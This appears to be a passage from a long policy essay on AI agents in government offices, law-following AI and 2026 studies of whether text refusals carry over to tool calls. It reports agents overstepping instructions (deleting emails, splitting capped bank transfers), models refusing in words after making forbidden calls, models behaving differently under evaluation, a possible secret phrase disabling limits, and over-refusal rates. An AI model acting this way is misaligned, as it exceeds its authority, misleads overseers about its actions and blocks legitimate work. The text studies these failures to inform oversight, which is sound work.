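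A shortage of willing writers matters more when a project needs many documents. Suppose a government wants to dismiss 5,000 officials unlawfully, and each dismissal needs a letter with individual reasons that takes a lawyer an hour to write. Sixty lawyers would need about two weeks, and any of them could object, warn the officials or go to a journalist. With an AI system, one person could produce the letters in an afternoon, and nobody else would know about them until they went out.

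Human drafters who are lawyers also risk losing their licences. John Eastman, who advised Trump on overturning the 2020 result, lost his and is now asking the Supreme Court to restore it. Cummings (2026) argues in *John Eastman’s Most Dangerous Supreme Court Case Yet* that restoring it would weaken the rule of law. The threat of discipline may be weakening. Cummings (2026) describes the Justice Department's suit in *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails* as part of a wider campaign to disable the D.C. Bar. An AI system has no licence to lose, although the official who uses it may have one.

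The Board's distinction suggests a narrower check than filtering every question about elections. An agent with access to the department's case files could write Clark's first draft but point out that the files did not support the claim about significant concerns. If the user still wanted a version for signature, the agent could decline until someone supplied evidence. The agent would have less need to guess why people ask, because it would be comparing a factual claim with the office's own records. A student or journalist asking how such a letter might work would not trigger the check.

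The user could still go to another model or write the letter by hand. But the agent's warning would leave a dated record that the user had been put on notice, and the case against Clark depended on showing that he had been. For an office that keeps its logs, that record may be worth more than the refusal.

### Drafts that a computer can run

The third argument is that some drafts leave almost nothing for another person to do. If a memo recommends cancelling 10,000 voter registrations, staff have to find each voter and enter each change, and somebody may recognise a neighbour or notice a wrong birth date. If an agent instead puts the same 10,000 names into a file that the voter system can import, one person can upload it in a minute.

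An agent with only read access could produce this file without exceeding its permissions, so a check on the agent's own actions would find nothing wrong. But the agent would have done nearly all the work of the purge and removed the stage where many people might have noticed a problem.

A script can be even harder to review, because the person who approves it has to understand the code as well as its purpose. People who want to check documents therefore argue that an AI system should examine a request for a working script more closely than a request to explain what such a script would do.

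### Signing and uploading are actions too

People who would check only actions can reasonably reply that somebody still has to sign the order or upload the file, and an office can put its check there.

The reply mostly succeeds for uploads. An office can check each row of a file with the same fixed rule it applies to an agent's tool calls, whether the file came from an agent, another company's model or a clerk with a spreadsheet. A check inside one AI system covers only the files that system writes. The reply fails if the rule repeats the draft's mistake, as it could with the felony query, or if someone can run a script under an account that bypasses the import.

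Software can check a document's signatures by confirming that the signer holds the right office and that a second official has countersigned, but neither fact shows that the document is true. At Clark's hearing, Donoghue agreed that if an attorney general decided to send the letter, it would be the department's position, but he added that "it wouldn't be true."

If Trump had appointed Clark on January 3, a check on who may sign for the department would have let the letter through. Li and Zhao could answer that no attorney general has authority to issue a false finding, so the letter would still exceed the authority granted. That is a reasonable reading of auth(a) ⊆ A, but it makes checking the text part of checking the action, because somebody has to read the letter and compare it with the case files.

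The remaining dispute is over when to read a document. Reading it just before signature has clear advantages, because there are fewer documents at that stage, the wording is final, and the reader can be someone who knows the facts, as Rosen and Donoghue did. This works less well when an official can sign alone, as Martin did with his letter to Georgetown. If such an official drafts with an AI system, the request may be the only chance for anyone or anything else to catch a false claim before the letter goes out.

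## The case for agents that refuse unlawful orders themselves

A permission check can't stop an official who can rewrite its rules, and a countersignature can't stop one who may sign alone. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the agent itself to refuse unlawful orders. Their "law-following AI" works loyally for its principal, the person who gives it instructions, but won't break the law even on that person's direct order.

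O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. A henchman would still obey many laws. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a slower trip.

For most of the year, a law-following agent and a henchman in an election office would both cancel only the registrations of voters who had died. But if the official in charge ordered them to remove 5,000 eligible voters from districts that favour the opposition, the law-following agent would refuse, while the henchman would refuse only if it expected someone to catch the official. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give a similar example from tax collection, where henchmen could pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of a deliberate choice for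 a court to examine.

### Officials who refuse or delay

A human official has reasons to hesitate that an obedient AI agent lacks, such as fear of prison, a reputation to protect and a conscience. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI staff would leave nobody to refuse or delay an unlawful order. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, but a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

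Forethought worries most about armies, and is considering AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that could replace soldiers. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a leader might not need to automate the whole army. But AI staff loyal to a leader would also be dangerous in civilian offices, especially those that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

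South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 shows how much delay can matter. Late on December 3, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote. Kwak Jong-keun, the general who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to have the lawmakers dragged out. Kwak's troops didn't do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander had given him a similar order, and that he had told reinforcements heading to the Assembly not to cross the bridge.

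About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said lawmakers had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

The commanders had sent their troops to the Assembly, and some of those troops broke windows to get in. But the commanders stalled at the order that would have prevented the vote, which a henchman would have had no reason to do.

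A law-following agent might not have refused the first order either. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in an emergency, and the court took four months to rule that this declaration was unlawful. The order to drag out lawmakers was much easier to judge, because it would have stopped a vote that the constitution provides for. An agent that recognises one plainly unlawful order may therefore be able to interrupt an attempt like Yoon's without settling every constitutional question.

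Human officers also decide separately. Yoon's orders had to pass through many people, and a few reluctant ones were enough to slow the operation. Copies of a single model would probably all reach the same answer, so if one made a mistake, every unit would make it.

### Why lawsuits are a weak check

When officials break the law, the people they harm can sometimes sue them, and prosecutors can charge them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that these threats are much weaker when an AI agent replaces the official. In their example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to their eyesight. A warden who wants to punish the prisoner forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional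 rights. The state will probably pay the damages for the warden, even if its own immunity prevents the prisoner from suing it directly.

If an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same false instruction, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because it isn't a "person" under the statute. The state has no damages to pay on anyone's behalf, and the medical staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them. The prisoner might still have a claim against whoever put the agent in charge, but would have to prove that person's own fault.

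*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars who met in Cambridge. They disagreed about whether liability could control AI agents that companies use, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that liability would be the wrong tool even if it worked well, because a public servant who receives an illegal order should refuse it rather than obey and accept the penalty.

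### Duties without rights

It is odd to tell an AI agent to follow the law, because legal duties fall on persons and the law doesn't currently require anything of the agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare this to saying that cows should follow the law. They propose a new category, the "legal actor", rather than making AI agents legal persons. The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it any rights.

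The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction by giving young children many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues think the new category suits AI agents because an agent, unlike a cow, can read a statute and adjust what it does. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to existing models such as Spanish investment funds. These funds aren't legal persons, but they have tax numbers and their own assets, can be sued or fined, and need a regulator's authorisation to operate.

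Some participants at the workshop feared that duties for agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought that nobody could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues accept the second criticism but expect agents to need far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

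### Proof before deployment

An agent might disregard its duty, so the proposal also requires proof before deployment that it will comply. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this requirement to the rules that generally keep people with felony convictions out of the FBI.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress give agencies money to buy and run AI agents only on condition that the agents follow the law. Congress would specify in the statute which laws the agents must follow and how agencies must test for compliance. The condition would apply to agents that do the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but probably not to one that designs leaflets for national parks. Their examples don't include maintaining voter rolls, but an agent that can cancel registrations can affect who holds all the other powers, which is a strong reason to add this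 work.

The hardest part is testing whether an agent will refuse unlawful orders. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during an evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem, and add that a developer could build in a secret phrase that switches off a model's legal limits. A good score would therefore be evidence of how the agent behaves under test conditions, and an agency would still need to monitor it afterwards.

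### What lawfulness implies for drafts

Before acting, a law-following agent checks the action against the law, not against what the user authorised. If an office's grant covered every registration in one district, Li and Zhao's check would allow an order to cancel them all, but a law-following agent would refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that text, such as defamation, can also be unlawful. They focus on agents because an agent can do many more kinds of things than a text generator, and so can harm more of the interests that the law protects. Most drafts in an election office break no law, so a law-following agent would explain the rules on removing voters and would usually write a query that compares the voter file with a list of convictions.

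Whether an agent should refuse to write a draft depends on whether it knows what the draft is for. Federal law makes it a crime to conspire to deprive people of their constitutional rights. A clerk who writes a query after hearing that its purpose is to remove the governor's opponents may be joining such a conspiracy, even if somebody else runs the query. If the clerk didn't know the purpose, writing the same query would probably not be a crime. An agent following the same law would refuse the first request and fulfil the second.

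This test, like the D.C. Board's ruling on Jeffrey Clark's letter, depends on what the writer knew. But an official can easily avoid the test by not mentioning the purpose.

It also depends on what it means for software to know or intend something. Most participants in a workshop reported by O'Keefe and colleagues favoured attributing to an AI system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour. An auditor could then check whether the official's purpose appeared in the agent's instructions and whether the agent's steps served it.

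### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, points out that the constitution not only permits refusal but encourages it in some cases. Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

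O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which barred models from "producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions". The rule therefore covered both drafting and executing. Anthropic's wording may cover more drafting, because someone can assist with an illegitimate action by writing a memo that is itself legal. It also covers power grabs that break no law, which Forethought thinks developers need to address with separate rules. However, "illegitimate" is harder to define than "illegal".

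OpenAI (2025) asks its models to consider which actions with consequences outside the conversation are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also calls for "carefully controlling real-world side effects" when an agent has to fill in details by itself. An agent told to "clean up" a voter list should therefore find out what the official means before it cancels any registrations. Asking questions helps with misunderstandings, but it helps much less when an official deliberately orders an unlawful purge and the intent is already clear.

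These documents record what the companies want, and in 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unclear how well the models followed the law in practice. Another question is who gets to write such rules. An essay in Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a constitution normally protects people by limiting their rulers, whereas Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read. Law-following AI partly answers that objection, since legislatures and courts would set its limits.

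### When the law is in dispute

An agent can't reliably refuse unlawful orders if nobody agrees on what is lawful. Virginia had such a dispute in October 2024. Federal law bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election. A district court found that Virginia had probably broken this rule by cancelling the registrations of about 1,600 people it had identified as possible noncitizens, and ordered the state to restore them. Five days later the Supreme Court suspended the order without explaining why.

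O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide such questions. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might act on a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. Or it could predict how a court would rule. In the Virginia case, the prediction would have depended on which court the agent had in mind, and many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The agent would also have to leave out some things that affect outcomes. It shouldn't treat an act as lawful because it expects a bribed judge or a presidential pardon.

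Hernandez Delgado raises the deeper problem that an agent may follow the letter of the law and still find a way around its purpose. Following the purpose requires the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law.

Proponents of law-following agents respond by proposing a narrower requirement. An agent would have to obey a core of constitutional, criminal and tort law, but it could take some legal risks and would consult human lawyers in hard cases. People would then settle disputes like Virginia's, while the agent would still refuse to remove voters because of how they vote. However, an official could exploit this arrangement by making a plain violation look like a hard case.

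The president has a particular advantage here, because he can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. He usually delegates this to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office declares an order lawful, it isn't clear that Congress can require the government's agents to refuse it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it can, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court favours broad claims of executive power.

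If agents had to accept every official interpretation of the law, they could refuse an unlawful order from a county registrar, but not one from a president who was trying to keep power unlawfully and whose attorney general called the order lawful. Soldiers are a better model because they have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief.

One danger of giving judges the last word is that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases first to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

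### Agents that refuse too much

An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be little use to a government. It might also enforce rules more strictly than anyone intended. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

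*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. A language model wrote 1,290 requests from people who wanted help evading a rule. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule's content was indefensible, it was applied unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason to break it. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and an automated filter kept only cases where the injustice was obvious.

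Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another model classified the answers. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade rules that had no good claim to obedience. That figure includes sympathetic answers that suggested a legal route but left the person unable to do what they had asked.

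More than half the requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, which explains some of these refusals. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests.

The models did show some judgement. They helped with 32.9% of requests to evade an illegitimate authority's rules, but only 4.2% of the control requests. Of the models, Grok 4 helped people evade unjust rules most often (58.0% of the time), but it also helped them evade just rules a third of the time. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive than the other models but no more discerning.

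The models also discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of their answers about unjust rules, and in more than half of their refusals. Human reviewers found that the model used to classify the answers had overstated this somewhat. Even so, the models often seem to have noticed what was wrong with a rule and declined to help anyway.

Only some of those refusals would be correct for a law-following agent, since an unjust rule can be valid law. The illegitimate-authority cases are closer to a seizure of power, because they include rules from bodies that took power unlawfully or exceeded their jurisdiction. The models also refused about two thirds of these requests.

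This doesn't show that the same models would carry out a usurper's orders. A cautious model might refuse to help someone evade a decree and also refuse to help an official enforce one. But the result suggests a risk in training agents to respect rules in general. An agent that treats whatever rules are in force as binding may obey a usurper who gets as far as issuing decrees. Real attempts to usurp power would also be harder to judge than these cases, because the people behind them usually offer a legal argument.

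### Choosing a more obedient model

An official whose order is refused can look for another model. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their principals, since every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who wants to break the law. The funding condition would forbid agencies to use such a model, and courts could set aside orders that came from one. Forethought also proposes writing limits into the contracts between AI companies and governments, because a government can't change a contract by itself.

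A leader who is already breaking the law to stay in power may also ignore a funding condition or a contract. Forethought replies that many leaders would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. If the agents refuse, the leader has to replace them first, which takes time and may attract attention.

How much attention a refusal draws depends on how hard it is to replace whoever refused. Threats of mass resignation helped keep Trump from putting Clark in charge of the Justice Department. Replacing one model with another might take only a change to a setting, and no one would have to resign. A law-following agent's refusal is therefore most valuable where the official who gives the orders can't also choose the model.

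## Does a model that declines in text also decline to act?

A law-following agent protects voters only if its refusals also stop its tool calls. If an agent writes that it can't cancel a group of registrations but sends the cancellations anyway, those voters are still removed from the rolls. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in text, and Li and Zhao criticize refusal scores for this reason. In 2026 several research groups tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls. They often don't, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, its instructions and what the researchers counted.

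### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user wanted something the rules prohibited, such as patients' records. In five of these, the user tried a known way of manipulating a model, and in the other two the user simply asked. In two more scenarios per field, the user asked for something permitted.

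Every scenario ran under three versions of the model's standing instructions. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. The safety version also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and use all of them. There were 17,420 usable runs. The table covers the runs with a prohibited request and gives the share in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

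| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls are allowed. Under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs, and a model that uses no tools can't make a forbidden call. In the runs where it made at least one tool call, Claude stayed within the rules 23% of the time. All six models fell between 11% and 24% on this measure.

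That may be too harsh on Claude. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that opened data counted as forbidden, because the tool's description said the data was sensitive. A model could therefore refuse only by not calling those tools, and the narrower comparison drops the runs in which it did that. Not calling them is a real refusal if the same model uses its tools when a request is permitted, so an office would need to know whether it does.

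Cartagena and Teixeira also counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden call but refused the request in its final message. Under tool-encouraging instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. Under the safety instructions, the rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek, but there were still 219 runs, spread over all six models, in which the model refused in text after making a forbidden call.

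These refusals came after the tool calls had finished. In some runs the model may have opened the records, recognised what they were and declined to pass them on. That is a partial success for a patient's file, because the user never sees the data. A late refusal would not protect a voter file, since an agent that cancels a registration before declining has already removed the voter.

Employment, the field closest to a government personnel database, had the best average. Under neutral instructions, 56% of its runs contained no forbidden call, compared with 20% in education. The employment results ranged from 98% for Claude to 33% for DeepSeek.

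In a third of the runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls. Under neutral instructions, this blocking reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

A model's refusals and the access controls around it can undermine each other. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, writing that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The software blocked the calls, but nothing would have stopped them if an office had relaxed its access controls because its model was good at refusing.

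### Conditioned divergence

Another way to measure the gap is to make the same request twice, once in ordinary chat and once to a model that has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did this with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. If R is the set of requests that the model refused in chat, and U is the set that led to an unsafe call with tools, then

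conditioned divergence = |R ∩ U| / |R|

Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests and refuses eight of them in chat. With tools, it makes unsafe calls on five of the ten. It had also helped with two of those five in chat, so they can't be used to measure whether refusals carry over. It had refused the other three, so its conditioned divergence is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Gupta and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download. The figures below are for the normal version of each request with tools.

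| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to actions more than twice as often as Llama's. Someone choosing between them for an office agent could not see this difference in their chat scores. Model size did not predict how often refusals carried over either, since Llama is five times as large as Qwen and ten times as large as Command R.

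Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools, even for harmless requests. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

A model can't improve its conditioned divergence score just by refusing more often in chat. But the models' scores don't cover the same requests. A model that refuses only blatant requests in chat is scored only on those, and they should be the easiest to refuse with tools too. Some of the gap may also come from wording rather than from having tools, because the requests named the tools only when the model had them.

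Instructions made a large difference here too. When the standing instructions stressed safety, conditioned divergence was 3% for Gemma and 11% for Llama, compared with 25% and 37% under neutral instructions. Qwen's was still 39% with the safety instructions.

### Why tools weaken refusals

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which refusals disappear. They tested eight downloadable models in stages, using harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test for AI agents. In plain conversation, the models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the requests. Telling a model that it was an agent made little consistent difference.

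Showing the model the relevant tools reduced refusals by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the prompt still asked for an answer in words. When the prompt told the model to carry out the request, the total drop ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% when told to act.

The models still registered harm when they had tools, since Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. The sizes of the drops are approximate because a classifier judged the answers in conversation, while software checked the runs with tools for specific calls.

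Part of the cause may be the format of the tool list. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. Programmers usually describe tools to a model in a structured format with brackets and named fields. Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was reacting to that format or to the content of the descriptions.

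In Llama, an internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones less well when the model had the full set of agent instructions and tools than it did in chat. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with the agent instructions and tools. Rewriting the same tool descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.885, while keeping the structured format but replacing the descriptions with made-up words raised it only to 0.776. Two other small models also improved more with plain text.

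Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate this format with taking action. They propose having the model first judge the request using a plain-text description of the tools, then pass it to the normal agent only if it seems safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. An office could add this step without retraining the model, but roughly three in ten harmful requests would still get through.

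Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem inside the model, with less success. A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five of their models. But restoring the signal to its level in chat removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma, it removed 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Boosting the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed most of the harmless ones or made the output unusable. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than whether it chooses a safe action.

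### Newer models and contrary results

Some of the most striking figures come from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, refusal rates fell least for two newer models, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b, but they still fell by about 15 and 20 percentage points when the models were told to act.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gaps in recent commercial models. They gave 11 models harmful requests that came with pictures, with and without tools for examining the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 20.8% of the requests without tools and 25.5% with them. The failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 11 models refused less often with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average.

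Comparing GPT-5.4's 2.3-point gap with GPT-5.2's 79.3% doesn't show that OpenAI has solved the problem. Takehi and colleagues' tools could zoom in on a picture, label it, read text in it or run code on it. They scored the final answer, not the tool calls, so their experiment shows how using tools affects what a model writes. Newer models also weren't always better. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse more often than the older Opus 4.6 (20.8% against 13.6%).

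Replacing the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture barely changed how often the models failed to refuse (34.2%, against 34.0% with the real tool), so the information from the tool was not the main problem. Repeating the user's original request just before the final answer made refusals more common. This suggests that models partly lose track of a request while they work through a task, which could matter more in a long government procedure than in a short test.

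The best evidence that declining in text and declining to act are at least partly linked comes from Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. They then tested whether each model would use a tool to fetch a web page when given new harmful requests.

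Teaching a model to refuse in text can make it refuse to act. In three of the models, harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four, one used the tool noticeably less often for harmless requests, two stopped using it for them altogether, and one produced garbled calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so another training run might give different results.

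Their results before this training also help interpret Claude's avoidance of tools in *Mind the GAP*. Three commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests but for 93% to 99% of requests to summarise the same pages. The models were declining some harmful uses of tools, though far from all, rather than avoiding tools in general.

A model can also make no tool call and still write harmful text. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, fewer than any other downloadable model in the experiment. But when it made no call, it wrote a harmful answer from its existing knowledge 64.5% of the time. A test that looked only at tool calls would have rated it the safest of the seven. This gives some support to checking documents as well as actions, since an agent that never touches the voter file could still write a false justification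 for a purge.

### Asked for suggestions, the agent deletes

All these experiments start with a harmful request, but Zhang and colleagues' study of agents that overstep their instructions, described earlier, starts with ordinary ones. In its opening example, Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. Emily checks and finds that she has lost nothing important.

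Emily asked for a draft, and the agent executed it. In an election office, the equivalent would be a registrar asking which voters may have moved and the agent cancelling their registrations. Li and Zhao's objection to refusal scores applies here too, since the request was harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which are more recent than the models in most of the other studies. The overall overstepping rate was 19.2%, but it ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, the software around it and how much reasoning the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied with the software alone, from 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's agent software to 18.9% with Anthropic's. An office that tests a model in one product therefore can't assume it will overstep at the same rate when deployed in another.

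More reasoning made little difference overall, with the models overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They therefore probably didn't overstep because they had too little time to think, although the effect of extra reasoning varied across configurations.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the amount of reasoning and the field of work. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, since an agent that asks may also be more cautious in other ways during that run. The simulated user also always rejected proposals to exceed the instructions, which a busy official might not do.

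The 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks with pressures that might cause a failure, which probably raises the rate. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had specified for each task, so they would have missed any unexpected overstepping.

### Reading a record and changing one

Most of the forbidden calls in *Mind the GAP* open or export data, and every call in Nawal and colleagues' experiment fetches a web page. Those calls matter because a disclosure can't be undone, but an agent that improperly looks up a voter's address wouldn't necessarily cancel the voter's registration. A model might be more careful with a tool described as making changes.

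Gupta and colleagues included tools that change records or move money, such as one that changes a student's grade and one that starts a wire transfer. They counted some calls as unsafe because the model left out a required approval or filled the approval field with words that bypassed the requirement. Those calls resemble cancelling a registration without the registrar's approval. However, the divergence figures combine them with improper requests for data, and the researchers scored the calls without running them.

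Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied actions that change something. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B a simulated bank ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments to get around it. Each model received the same 250 prompts, 50 in each of five categories, with no tools, with tools and software that blocked prohibited transfers, and with tools but no block, for 1,500 runs in all.

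One model, when run as a chatbot, refused to transfer $2,000 because the amount was over the limit. When it had the transfer tool and nothing blocked it, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited. Llama broke the rules most often when the prompt described the transfer as something else, such as an internal adjustment. On those prompts, Llama broke the rules in 85% of runs with tools, and Mistral in 76%.

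The claim that having tools is a primary cause of these violations needs some qualification. On the plainest prompts, Llama broke the rules in 63% of runs with tools, but Mistral never did. Tools alone were therefore not enough to make Mistral break the rules, and the way the prompt described the transfer also mattered. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the detailed results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, even without tools.

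On prompts that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs when nothing blocked them. An auditor who looked only at completed transfers would greatly underestimate how often the model tried. The log for a voter file should therefore include blocked cancellations as well as successful ones.

Llama broke the limit less often when the prompt claimed administrative authority (44%) than when it was plain (63%), while Mistral broke it more often (26% against 0%). The test used two old models and an invented bank, so it is weak evidence of how a current agent would respond to an election official. The results still suggest that an office should test how its agent responds to orders that appear to come from a senior person, because it can't assume whether such orders will make the agent more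 or less likely to break a limit.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether agents become more careful when more is at stake. They wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would directly harm safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant overall. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when overstepping would cause harm. Direct harm isn't the same as a change to a record, but the result gives an office little reason to expect that an agent that is careless when reading records will take more care when changing them.

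### Requests about political power

The experiments on tools mostly concern crime, privacy and everyday office work. Two other studies asked models for help with gaining or abusing power, but neither gave them tools for taking action.

In *PowerBench* (2026), Martorell, Brau and colleagues put 576 requests to 24 models from American and Chinese developers. In a third of the requests, the user wanted to take power from someone else. The models refused 23.6% of these on average, including 13.8% when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. They also refused requests about power more often in government settings.

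Those rates are low compared with the refusal rates for harmful requests in the tool experiments, but they are not necessarily worrying. The requests described a goal without naming a method, so a model could often help by suggesting something lawful, such as campaigning for office. The low rates do mean that conditioned divergence would cover only part of the risk, because it starts from the requests that a model refuses in chat, and a model may not refuse many of the requests about power.

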